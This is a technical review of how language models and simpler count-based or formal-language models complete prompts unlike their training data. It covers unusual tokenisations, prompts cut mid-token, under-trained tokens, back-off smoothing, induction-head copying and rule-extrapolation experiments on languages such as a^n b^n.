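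Sometimes the impossible version of a prompt works better. The tokeniser of Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as thousands separators do, the model's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. With one token per character, its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% at identifying what a piece of code does, and from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters.

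English may be an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on six benchmarks in 27 languages. With random tokenisation, Gemma 3 12B lost an average of 9.9% of its normal score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8%. With one token per character, the losses were 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0%, respectively. Llama's 23.8% loss is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, although the benchmarks differ.

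Finer tokenisation also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might explain the drop in performance. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by keeping only tokenisations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the drop remained, so the unfamiliar token boundaries themselves seem to matter. Performance fell slightly less in a larger model. On a multilingual question-answering benchmark, the relative drop was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

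Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on several tokenisations of the same English questions, which makes some formerly impossible prefixes possible. With their best scheme, accuracy under random tokenisation rose from 71.8% to 74.8% across the 27 languages. But accuracy under canonical tokenisation also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random tokenisation barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Fine-tuning on the same number of copies, all in the canonical tokenisation, brought accuracy under random tokenisation to 73.7%. Varying the tokenisation, which they present as an effective remedy, therefore added only about one percentage point, and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on more copies of the questions.

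### Understanding an impossible prompt and continuing it

Models without instruction tuning behave quite differently from instruction-tuned ones, which seem to recognise the text behind the tokens and carry on as usual. When Zheng and colleagues gave models without instruction tuning requests with one token per character, the output was barely readable, with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At most 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common English words. Yet the output sometimes showed that the model had picked up the request. The reply to a recipe request from someone who liked having guests included a garbled sentence about being glad that they enjoyed having guests at home.

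Instruction tuning accounted for most of the improvement. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways and again measured the share of common English words in its output. The share was 79% with ordinary instruction tuning. It fell to 7% when they removed the markers that separate the request from the response, and to 18% when they kept the markers but replaced each request and response with two halves of a single passage. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format worked about as well as the usual markers. The model apparently has to learn both that the response is a separate turn and where that turn begins.

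Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat unusual tokenisations as misspellings. Misspellings tend to occur together in ordinary text, so a model that continues text in the same style produces more of them. An instruction-tuned model, however, has learned to answer fluently regardless of how the request looks.

Two further tests support this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a word from its unusual tokenisation about 91% of the time without instruction tuning and 92% with it, so both versions recognised the words. Zheng and colleagues then showed each version a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word with an unusual tokenisation, and asked which one was misspelled. The scores were 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model may treat both items as misspelled, but it may also just be bad at the task, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

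The models in these tests usually wrote their answers in canonical tokens, even when the prompt contained none. The prefix as a whole still has probability zero, but Zheng and colleagues suspect that the canonical tokens help with longer answers, because the model soon has some normal text of its own to build on. The three models did keep more of their scores on short-answer benchmarks than on multiple-choice ones. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses on the two short-answer benchmarks across languages, so the pattern may depend on the tasks.

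### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

A tokeniser can also cause trouble with an ordinary prompt if the prompt ends partway through a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is g, but the tokeniser encodes "processin" as "process" followed by "in", whereas "processing" is a single token. A small Llama 3.2 model gave g a probability of only 0.002. It gave the whole phrase a probability of about 5 in 100 million with its canonical tokens, and about 30 million times less when "processing" was split into "process", "in" and "g".

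The prefix in this failure is possible, because a typing error or a dropped g can produce "process" followed by "in" in the training text. But the tokeniser never produces a separate g after those two tokens, because it would have encoded "processing" as one token. The distribution over tokens therefore gives g a probability of zero, and the model has learned this fairly well. Its prediction is nearly right for tokens, but the user cares about letters, and for those it is badly wrong.

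English speakers seldom notice the problem because tokenisers don't usually merge across spaces, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends with a complete token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and when Xu and colleagues tested seven tokenisers, 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token. German joins words into compounds, and the rate there ranged from 3% to 38%. In computer code, tokenisers often merge several punctuation marks into one token, and for six of the seven, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token.

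Xu and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying the start of the repetition, which ended at a word boundary inside a token. They then ran the test again without the partial token. For code, they used punctuation boundaries instead. These are the results for Qwen3 32B and for two remedies.

| Prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
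| Partial token removed | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ends inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ends inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits its tokeniser more closely and so gives g a lower probability. By contrast, Ghosh and Jyothi found that larger models were slightly better at reading unusual tokenisations. This difference makes sense because the training loss is lower when a model gives g a low probability after "process" and "in", but doesn't depend on what the model does after a tokenisation that never occurs in training.

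Token healing deletes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, allowing only tokens consistent with the deleted letters. Deleting one token isn't always enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of prompting GPT-2 with "Hello, worl", where the most likely token after healing produces "worlwide".

The same paper attributes the problem to conditioning on the prompt's tokens, when a user who types "worl" has specified only the letters that the text begins with. The right calculation considers every token sequence whose text begins with those letters, including sequences whose last token extends beyond them, and weights each by its probability. ByteSampler does this by building a tree of the valid token sequences that cover the prompt. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it needed about one extra run of the network per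 prompt on average.

Another option is to change the training distribution. Zheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both report that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training, so that the model was also trained on the separate pieces. The developers did not report a comparison without this step, so outsiders don't know how much it helped.

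### Tokens that training hardly touched

In an unusual tokenisation of "cat", each token is common in the training data and only the combination is new. Some vocabularies also contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the training data. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, and they may use different text for each step. A string that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token, even if the training text hardly contains it. Any prefix that includes such a token has zero or negligible probability under the training distribution.

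The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described it in a 2023 blog post, after finding that models often failed even to repeat it. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents automatic methods for finding under-trained tokens in other language models.

The cause is that a network represents each token by its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts to help predict what comes next. If a token never appears in the input, the predictions provide no information about what its embedding should be, so the numbers stay close to their random starting values or shrink under weight decay. A model can use what it has learned about "c", "a" and "t" to make sense of a new tokenisation of "cat", but it has learned almost nothing about " SolidGoldMagikarp"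 that it could use in the same way.

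## How a model computes a completion for a prefix it was never trained on

In older language models based on counting, the designer writes a rule for contexts that never occurred in training. A neural network completes a prefix like "aba" with the same weights it uses for ordinary prefixes, without a separate rule.

### Count-based models and back-off

Take a trigram model, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous two, and train it on eight strings of a^n b^n: four copies of "ab", two of "aabb", and one each of "aaabbb" and "aaaabbbb". The pair "ab" occurs eight times. The string ends there in four cases and continues with b in the other four, so each gets a probability of 1/2. But after the prefix "aba" the last two letters are "ba", and the estimate for b is

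count(bab) / count(ba) = 0/0

*Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data* (Katz, 1987) gave what became a standard remedy, developed for speech recognisers at IBM. The model backs off by dropping the oldest token from the context and trying again. Here the shorter context is "a", which is followed by b in eight of its 15 occurrences and by a in the other seven, so b gets a probability of 8/15. If the model writes b, the last two letters are "ab" and it stops with probability 1/2, so it completes "aba" as "abab" about 27% of the time.

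Back-off also gives probability to tokens that never followed a familiar context. In the eight strings, a never follows "ab". The model takes, say, half a count each from b and end-of-sequence, the continuations it has counted, and gives the freed probability of 1/8 to a. This usually works well in English, where most continuations missing from a sample are missing by chance. But the rules of a^n b^n forbid a after b, so the model now breaks them one time in eight after "ab".

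Other rules give different completions from the same counts. Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney's 1995 method also backs off, but in the shorter context it counts how many different words came before a word, not how often the word occurred. Suppose "Francisco" occurs 200 times, always after "San", and "chairs" occurs 100 times, after 50 different words. If a model backs off all the way to single words, plain frequencies make "Francisco" twice as likely as "chairs", while Kneser and Ney's counts make "chairs" 50 times as likely as "Francisco".

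*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that a variant of Kneser–Ney smoothing consistently beat the alternatives. This variant always mixes the longer and shorter contexts, instead of using the shorter one only when a count is missing. Researchers could compare these methods on ordinary text because it contains many word sequences that are absent from the training data. They can't use test strings from a^n b^n to choose which rule to apply after "aba", because no string in that language contains "aba".

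### The same weights for every prefix

A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. Each layer then updates the list at every position. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The list at the last position after the last layer is the hidden state h, from which the model computes

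next-token probabilities = softmax(W × h)

where W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. These operations work on any list of numbers, so an impossible prefix never leads to 0/0.

A very small network shows how weights that fit legal prefixes can also produce a completion for an illegal one. Its hidden state contains a number c, the number of b's still missing, which goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. On "aab", c goes 1, 2, 1, so the network adds one b and stops. On "aba", c goes 1, 0, 1, so the network again adds one b and stops, although no training string started with "aba".

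### Three machines that agree on every legal prefix

The arithmetic could easily have been different. Consider three machines that all start with an a and toss a coin after each a to decide whether to write another. Once a b has appeared, they write b's until c reaches zero and then stop. They differ only in what they do with an a that comes straight after a b:

- The total counter adds 1 to c, as for any other a.
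- The stopper ends the string as soon as it can.
- The block counter sets c back to 1, so it matches only the last block of a's.

No legal prefix contains an a after a b, so all three machines have a KL divergence of zero from the training distribution. After illegal prefixes they disagree:

| Prefix | Total counter | Stopper | Block counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab (legal) | aabb | aabb | aabb |
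| abaa | abaabb (obeys R1) | abaa (breaks R1) | abaabb (obeys R1) |
| abbaa | abbaab (obeys R1) | abbaa (breaks R1) | abbaabb (breaks R1) |

The block counter satisfies R1 (equal numbers of a's and b's) on "abaa" only because the opening "ab" happens to balance. When it completes "abbaa", the full string has three a's and four b's. It would therefore get a perfect score for R1 on a test made up of prefixes like "abaa", even though it doesn't follow the rule.

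Even the total counter obeys R1 only when b's are missing. On "bbaab", the longer example of Mészáros and colleagues, c ends at −1 and the machine stops, although one more a would balance the string. A different machine could add a's whenever c is negative, and c is never negative on a legal prefix. Many network units replace negative numbers with zero. If the network stores c in such a unit, c goes 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 on "abbaa", and the total counter adds one b too many, as the block counter does.

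A real network's response to an illegal prefix can't be set separately, because the same weights also have to work on legal ones. This limits the possible responses but doesn't obviously leave only one. The total counter is simple, but the preference for simplicity doesn't come from the data. The Transformers that Mészáros and colleagues trained on a^n b^n obeyed R1 in about two thirds of their completions of illegal prefixes.

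Looking inside a network might reveal which of the three machines it resembles, but researchers would have to examine its hidden states after illegal prefixes, because all three machines keep the same count on legal ones. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) used probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's hidden states. In Transformers trained on languages such as balanced brackets, the probes found signs of a stack, a pile of items that grows and shrinks at the top. With one kind of bracket, the height of the stack is a count much like c. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, objects that probes establish nothing about causes, and looks for causal evidence instead.

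### Local and global cues

Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, looked for a pattern in what trained networks predict after a surprising word, such as after "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They compared the networks' next-word probabilities with two simple predictions. The local prediction uses only the last word, so it is whatever usually follows "ate", much as in back-off. The global prediction uses everything except the last word, so it is whatever usually comes two words after "the pizza" in such a sentence.

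They also tried combining the two, either with a weighted average or with a log-linear mixture:

mixture(word) ∝ global(word)^λ1 × local(word)^λ2

Here λ1 and λ2 are weights between 0 and 1, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. With made-up probabilities for three possible next words and equal weights of 1/2, the combinations look like this:

| Next word | Local | Global | Average | Log-linear |
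|---|---|---|---|---|
| dinner | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The average gives a fair probability to any word that suits either cue. The log-linear mixture favours "the", which suits both.

Bau and Andreas tested how networks complete prefixes they were never trained on, using random formal languages, each defined by eight states and 128 symbols that lead from one state to another. They trained networks on 128,000 strings, then took the beginning of a legal string and added a symbol that could not come next, so the resulting prefix had a probability of exactly zero. For English, Finnish and Mandarin, they cut sentences off at random points and added a common word to which their trained model assigned a very low probability there.

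The local prediction fitted the networks well on the formal languages and English but badly on Finnish and Mandarin, where the global prediction did better. Bau and Andreas could not explain the difference by word order or word structure. A mixture usually fitted better than either prediction alone, with the log-linear version slightly ahead. In several cases, a mixture fitted almost as well as a second network trained on the same data from a different random start. Bau and Andreas chose the weights to suit the test prefixes, which overstates how well the mixtures fit, but tuning one or two weights can't explain much of the fit over 100 or 200 prefixes.

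They also offer a partial explanation, based on a simple log-linear model instead of a deep network. For each possible next word, this model adds three scores: one for the global context, one for the last word and one for the combination of the two. If the combination never occurred in training, no data support its score, so weight decay pulls it to zero and only the other two scores remain. The softmax exponentiates their sum, so the prediction is a product of a global and a local part.

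The proof assumes that either cue alone predicts the training text almost as well as both together, with a gap of at most ε. The mixture's probabilities then differ from the model's by at most e^(4ε/λ) − 1, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. This bound is weak. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so it rules nothing out once ε exceeds about 17% of λ. Bau and Andreas acknowledge this weakness and the difference between their simple model and a real network.

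The mixture doesn't help much with a^n b^n. In the prefix "aaba", the last letter is a, which is always followed by a or b, so the local prediction gives end-of-sequence a probability of zero. A legal string that starts with "aab" must be "aabb", so the global prediction is that the string ends after the fourth letter. No token has a positive probability under both, so the product is zero everywhere and we can't rescale it. A trained network gives each of these tokens some small probability, so its completion depends on small values that the loss hardly constrains. Neither cue involves counting, so neither would produce the total counter.

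Adding noise during training can change which prediction fits better. The global prediction tended to fit better when Bau and Andreas replaced random input words, and the local prediction when they randomly switched off parts of the hidden state. The effects were small, and in natural languages the first may only mean that the networks relied less on context altogether.

The language a^n b^n shows why replacing input tokens could have this effect. Suppose we occasionally change one letter of the prefix but not the token to predict. The prefix "aaba" can now arise from "aabb", after which the string ends, or from "aaaa", after which a and b are equally likely. Under p, "aabb" has probability 1/4 and "aaaa" has probability 1/8, so the best prediction after "aaba" is end-of-sequence with probability 2/3, and a and b with probability 1/6 each. The noise makes the impossible prefix possible and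 so determines its completion, which mostly matches what the stopper does. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) proposes a model based on a similar idea, which randomly perturbs the prefix before predicting each token.

Large models also seem to rely on associations when a word doesn't fit. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that under certain conditions Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". The explorer is more plausible, since a person can write a ticket, but brakes are more closely associated with cars.

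### Drift towards a constant prediction

If a prefix is so strange that no cue in it is useful, a network may fall back on an average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, which was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this best prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data.

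They attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond to the kinds of features that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that match the weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these give roughly the average prediction.

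In the coin-tossing version of a^n b^n, an average string has two a's, two b's and one end-of-sequence token, so the constant prediction is 40%, 40% and 20%. Suppose a network's biases give exactly these values, and after "aab" the features add 5 to the score for b. The probability of b is then 99%. If the features shrink to a fifth of their size, it drops to 64%, and if they vanish, to 40%. A network that had fallen back completely on the constant prediction would write an average of four more random letters after "aba" before stopping.

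Kang and colleagues saw this pattern in eight datasets, but seven contained images and the only text dataset was a classification task on Amazon reviews, so the evidence for text generation is indirect. The pattern also had exceptions. Images that an attacker had optimised to fool a network produced larger features rather than smaller ones. When the researchers added speckled noise to photographs, the predictions of a network that estimated people's ages moved away from the average, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

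*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a related effect in language models. As questions became less familiar, fine-tuned models' answers moved towards the typical answers to the unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. The answer a model falls back on can therefore differ from the average over all the data, and developers can change it by changing the fine-tuning answers to unfamiliar questions.

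"aba" probably would not cause such a drift, because its letters are all familiar and only their order is wrong. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a short forum comment, suggests that models revert to a baseline when they can extract no useful information from an input, but blend known behaviours when familiar features appear in new combinations. This is only a guess, but it would reconcile Kang and colleagues' results with those of Bau and Andreas.

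### Copying from the prefix

A network can also look for a pattern in the prefix itself and continue it. In Transformers, pairs of attention heads do this. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and brings in information from the positions with high weights. Suppose the prefix is "K Q R T K". The pair works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. The position of Q now also carries the information "preceded by K".
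2. In a later layer, an induction head starts from the final K, finds the position marked "preceded by K", and raises the probability of the token there, which is Q.

To study how copying arises, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small Transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. They tested the models with repeated segments of 25 tokens and a different distribution of tokens. A one-layer Transformer learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer Transformer did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps it suddenly began to copy the segment correctly, including in the test sequences.

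At the same moment, the weights of the two layers became aligned. The induction head compares the current token's embedding x with the recorded token's embedding y by calculating x × M × y, where the matrix M combines weights from both layers. After the jump, M was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, plus noise. The result is roughly proportional to the dot product of x and y, which tends to be largest when the two tokens are the same. The comparison therefore works for sequences that never appeared in training.

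The network learned the general rule only if the training data were varied enough. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the network failed to learn it within 20,000 steps. With small pools, the network could memorise the segments instead and still do well in-distribution.

Large models use the same mechanism on strange prompts. Song and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest induction heads in several models and gave them simple reasoning tasks. On normal prompts, accuracy hardly changed. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names or category labels, it fell far more than after the removal of 50 random heads. They ran a similar test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a version with random numbers and with symbols such as "@%" for names and objects. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

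| Heads removed | GSM8K | Version with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 96% |
| 150 induction heads | 86% | 61% |
| 150 random heads | 89% | 98% |
| 250 induction heads | 51% | 51% |
| 250 random heads | 87% | 94% |

Removing 150 heads lowers scores only on the unfamiliar version. But the difference disappears when 250 are removed, and in Llama 2 70B, removing just 100 induction heads sharply lowered scores on both versions. Song and colleagues suggest that even the familiar version requires copying, because step-by-step solutions reuse intermediate results. The scores on the two versions also aren't directly comparable, because the version with symbols has only 12 problem templates.

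More recent work suggests that copying involves more than a few specialised heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy single tokens and others that copy whole words made of several tokens. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gave models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the improvement on the second block. Disabling a larger group of connected heads removed almost all of the improvement, although most of these heads had little effect individually.

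Copying may also account for many good predictions after rare contexts in ordinary text. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined cases in which a model accurately predicted the next token after a context that was rare in its training data. In 61% of these cases, the context's last token had appeared earlier in the same text, followed by the same token, compared with 11.2% elsewhere. Copying would have been enough in those cases, but the model may have made the prediction another way.

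If a large language model received only the letters "aba" and relied on copying, it would match the last a with the first one and predict b, as the total counter does. But it would then match the new b with the earlier b, predict a, and keep alternating a and b indefinitely. So a correct first token after an illegal prefix is poor evidence that a model follows R1, and tests of rule extrapolation have to cover the whole completion.

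## Rule extrapolation: experiments on small formal languages

In a test of rule extrapolation, the training language has two rules. The prompt breaks one, and researchers check whether the completed string obeys the other. Mészáros and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual test of compositional generalisation, in which a learner sees the parts separately and has to combine them. Here the training strings always obey both rules, and the test is whether the network has learned them separately.

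### Two scores for each completion

On a^n b^n, the main score applies R1 (equal numbers of a's and b's) to the whole string, meaning the prompt and the completion together. No completion can rescue R2 (no a after a b) for the whole string, so the other score applies R2 to the completion alone. Take the prompt "abbb":

| Completion | Whole string | R1, whole string | R2, completion only |
|---|---|---|---|
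| aa | abbbaa | obeys | obeys |
| abaa | abbbabaa | obeys | breaks |
| b | abbbb | breaks | obeys |
| nothing | abbb | breaks | obeys |

On this language a model can get full marks for R2 by always stopping at once, so R1 is the more informative score.

Both Mészáros and colleagues and Reizinger and colleagues use all 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's as prompts, of which 251 are OOD. Four of the OOD prompts, such as "aaabbbbb", contain no a after a b but already have too many b's. What R1 demands depends on the balance of letters in the prompt:

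| Letters in the OOD prompt | Number of prompts | Simplest way to satisfy R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four of each | 69 | stop at once |
| More a's than b's | 89 | add b's |
| More b's than a's | 93 | add a's |

### Three ways of training the same network

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer Transformer on all 128 members of a^n b^n with up to 256 letters. They compared three training regimes:

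- Ordinary training used only the next-token loss on legal strings.
- Adversarial training added a loss term on illegal strings in which one letter outnumbered the other by one. The first eight letters served as the prompt, and the extra term applied only to the rest, so the network learned to complete such prompts in a way that breaks R1.
- Oracle training did the same with completions that made the numbers equal.

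| Training | Validation loss | Mean R1 accuracy on OOD prompts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 ± 0.0011 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 ± 0.0009 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Oracle | 0.0199 ± 0.0003 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The extra loss terms show that networks of this size can fit the legal strings about equally well and still respond to OOD prompts in opposite ways. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. They ran ordinary training with 20 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices.

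They describe all three losses as the same and minimal, which is only approximately true. The training set contains each of the 128 strings once, so even a perfect model has an average loss of log2(128) = 7 bits per string, or 4.85 nats, from predicting n. The longest string requires 257 predictions, including end-of-sequence. If the loss is averaged over 257 positions for every string, with padding after the shorter ones, the minimum is 4.85/257, or about 0.0189.

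Other architectures later reached 0.019 on the same language, so the published figures were probably calculated this way. If so, the excess over the minimum gives a KL divergence of about 1.0 bits per string for ordinary training, 1.3 for adversarial training and 0.4 for oracle training. The networks with the lowest loss also obeyed R1 most often, so differences in loss somewhat confound the comparison with the oracle. But the ordinary and adversarial losses differ by less than the spread among the ordinary runs, while R1 accuracy falls from 43.7% with ordinary training to zero with adversarial training.

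### How well would a simple strategy do?

A score of 43.7% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Reizinger and colleagues take chance performance to be zero, based on how the network behaved before training. Mészáros and colleagues calculate it for a model that picks a, b or end-of-sequence with equal probability at each step, and get 15.4%. If the prompt has equal numbers of a and b, this random model also ends with equal numbers about 45% of the time. If one letter is ahead by two, it does so about 7% of the time, and with larger gaps, 1% or less.

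Some deterministic strategies do much better. Except for the random guesser's score, the figures below are calculated from counts of the 251 prompts, not measured in experiments.

| Strategy | R1 accuracy on OOD prompts |
|---|---|
| Pick each token at random | 15.4% |
| Match only the last block of a's, then stop | 39 of 251 (15.5%) |
| Stop at once | 69 of 251 (27.5%) |
| Add b's until the numbers match, but never add a's | 158 of 251 (62.9%) |
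| Add whichever letter is missing | 251 of 251 (100%) |

A model that ignored both rules and stopped at once would score 27.5%, well above the stated chance level. All 20 ordinary runs scored higher, so they did more than stop. If all their completions counted towards the score, the average run obeyed R1 on about 110 prompts, 41 more than it would have by stopping at once.

The best of the 20 runs scored 62.9%, the same as the total counter described earlier, which adds b's but never a's. Every OOD prompt contains a b, and in the training strings no a ever follows a b. A network that never writes an a after a b can't satisfy R1 on the 93 prompts that need more a's, so it can't score above 62.9%. This limit may explain the match, but it could also be a coincidence, because completing any 158 prompts correctly would give the same percentage. The best run was an outlier, since the standard deviation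 across runs was only 4.7 percentage points.

A machine that matches the last block counts perfectly within each block, but its R1 score is no better than random guessing. A low R1 score therefore doesn't show that a network has failed to learn to count.

### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues asked whether rule extrapolation occurs only in Transformers or only with the language a^n b^n. They chose six languages from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies languages by the kind of grammar needed to generate them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language, but context-free languages may require a stack, and context-sensitive languages may require more than a stack.

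| Language | Level | R1 | R2 | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any a's and b's | regular | even number of a's | starts with b | start with a |
| b^n a^2m | regular | even number of a's | b's before a's | have one a before the b's |
| a^n b^n | context-free | equal numbers | a's before b's | cannot become legal |
| Nested brackets | context-free | square brackets pair up and nest | round brackets pair up and nest | start with ")[" |
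| a^n b^n c^n | context-sensitive | equal numbers | a's, then b's, then c's | cannot become legal |
| Crossing brackets | context-sensitive | square brackets pair up | round brackets pair up | start with ")[" |

Crossing brackets allow strings like "([)]", where the pairs overlap.

They trained five kinds of model: a linear model, an LSTM, an xLSTM, Mamba and a Transformer. The linear model has no non-linear steps and serves mainly as a baseline. The xLSTM is a 2024 extension of the LSTM with a larger, matrix-shaped memory. Mamba is a state space model, which replaces attention with a running summary and learns what to keep in it. The Transformer had seven layers.

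The table gives R1 accuracy on OOD prompts, with the test loss in brackets.

| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any a's and b's | 0.500 | 0.500 (4.553) | 0.862 (0.276) | 0.679 (0.284) | 0.591 (0.274) | 0.445 (0.277) |
| b^n a^2m | 0.500 | 0.513 (1.927) | 1.000 (0.037) | 1.000 (0.037) | 0.959 (0.038) | 0.067 (0.039) |
| a^n b^n | 0.154 | 0.275 (2.553) | 0.376 (0.019) | 0.438 (0.019) | 0.296 (0.019) | 0.657 (0.022) |
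| Nested brackets | 0.127 | 0.000 (6.145) | 0.543 (0.266) | 0.689 (0.273) | 0.644 (0.277) | 0.980 (0.273) |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.003 | 0.000 (2.657) | 0.068 (0.017) | 0.116 (0.017) | 0.099 (0.017) | 0.187 (0.024) |
| Crossing brackets | 0.127 | 0.000 (4.013) | 1.000 (0.645) | 0.767 (0.671) | 0.684 (0.675) | 0.980 (0.640) |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no single architecture is best at everything. The Transformer does best on both counting languages and on nested brackets, while the LSTM is best or tied for best on the two regular languages. Excluding the linear model, which never learned the languages, the loss predicts these differences poorly. For example, on a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, the Transformer has the highest loss of the four neural networks but also the highest R1 accuracy.

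On a^n b^n, the linear model scores 27.5% by stopping immediately on every prompt. Mamba scores barely higher, at 29.6%, so its result on this language is very weak evidence that it extrapolates R1. The LSTM scores 37.6% with a standard deviation of 20.9 points, so its runs must have varied widely.

The scores on a^n b^n c^n are the lowest, but they give clearer evidence of extrapolation. Each prompt has five letters, which can't be divided equally among a's, b's and c's, so a model that stops at once scores zero. Random guessing scores 0.3%. All four networks beat both baselines, but they score far below a strategy that adds the missing b's and c's but never a's. By the same kind of counting, that strategy would satisfy R1 on 107 of 239 OOD prompts, or 44.8%.

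The bracket tests are easier in that the model only has to close one square bracket to satisfy R1, because each OOD prompt is ")[" followed by a string whose brackets already match. The model has practised this in training, since every open square bracket in a legal string is closed. The LSTM's drop on nested brackets is therefore surprising. It obeyed R1 on 96.1% of in-distribution prompts but only 54.3% of OOD prompts. Mamba and the xLSTM scored about 70% in-distribution and only slightly less on OOD prompts, so most of their OOD errors come from not having learned the language well.

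The R2 scores are hard to compare across languages. A linear model that stops immediately scored 100% for R2 on the completions of a^n b^n but 0% on b^n a^2m, so the scoring apparently treats empty completions differently for the two languages. The LSTM obeyed R1 on every OOD prompt of b^n a^2m and also scored 0% for R2.

### Why Transformers might struggle with parity

Both regular languages require the network to track parity, or whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is why the Transformer did badly on them. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2023), who report that Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a short program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language whose operations imitate what a Transformer can compute, and that parity is hard for Transformers without special tricks. Delétang and colleagues (2022) had also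 compared architectures on tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, focusing on longer inputs.

An LSTM reads one token at a time, so it needs only one bit of memory for parity, which it flips at each a. A Transformer processes all positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers. An attention head that weights every position equally can compute the share of a's, but in a string of 100 letters, one more a changes that share by only 0.01. The network can decide whether the a's outnumber the b's by checking whether the share is above one half, but for parity it has to switch its answer each time the share rises by 0.01.

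Later theory calls such functions sensitive, because changing any single letter changes the output. Parity is the extreme case. An averaging mechanism gives each letter less influence as the string gets longer, which makes parity hard to learn, though a Transformer of suitable size can still represent it on strings of limited length.

Recent work suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to tiny networks. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning failed to teach Qwen and Mistral models to track parity over larger sets of inputs than they had been trained on. Accuracy improved substantially with a method that has the model work out a new task from its relation to known ones. But longer inputs are a different challenge from a prompt that breaks a rule, so this result supports the claim about parity more than any claim about rule extrapolation.

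In Mészáros and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer also failed on legal prompts:

| Language | Network | R1, in-distribution | R1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any a's and b's | LSTM | 0.926 | 0.862 |
| b, then any a's and b's | Transformer | 0.393 | 0.445 |
| b^n a^2m | LSTM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| b^n a^2m | Transformer | 0.158 | 0.067 |

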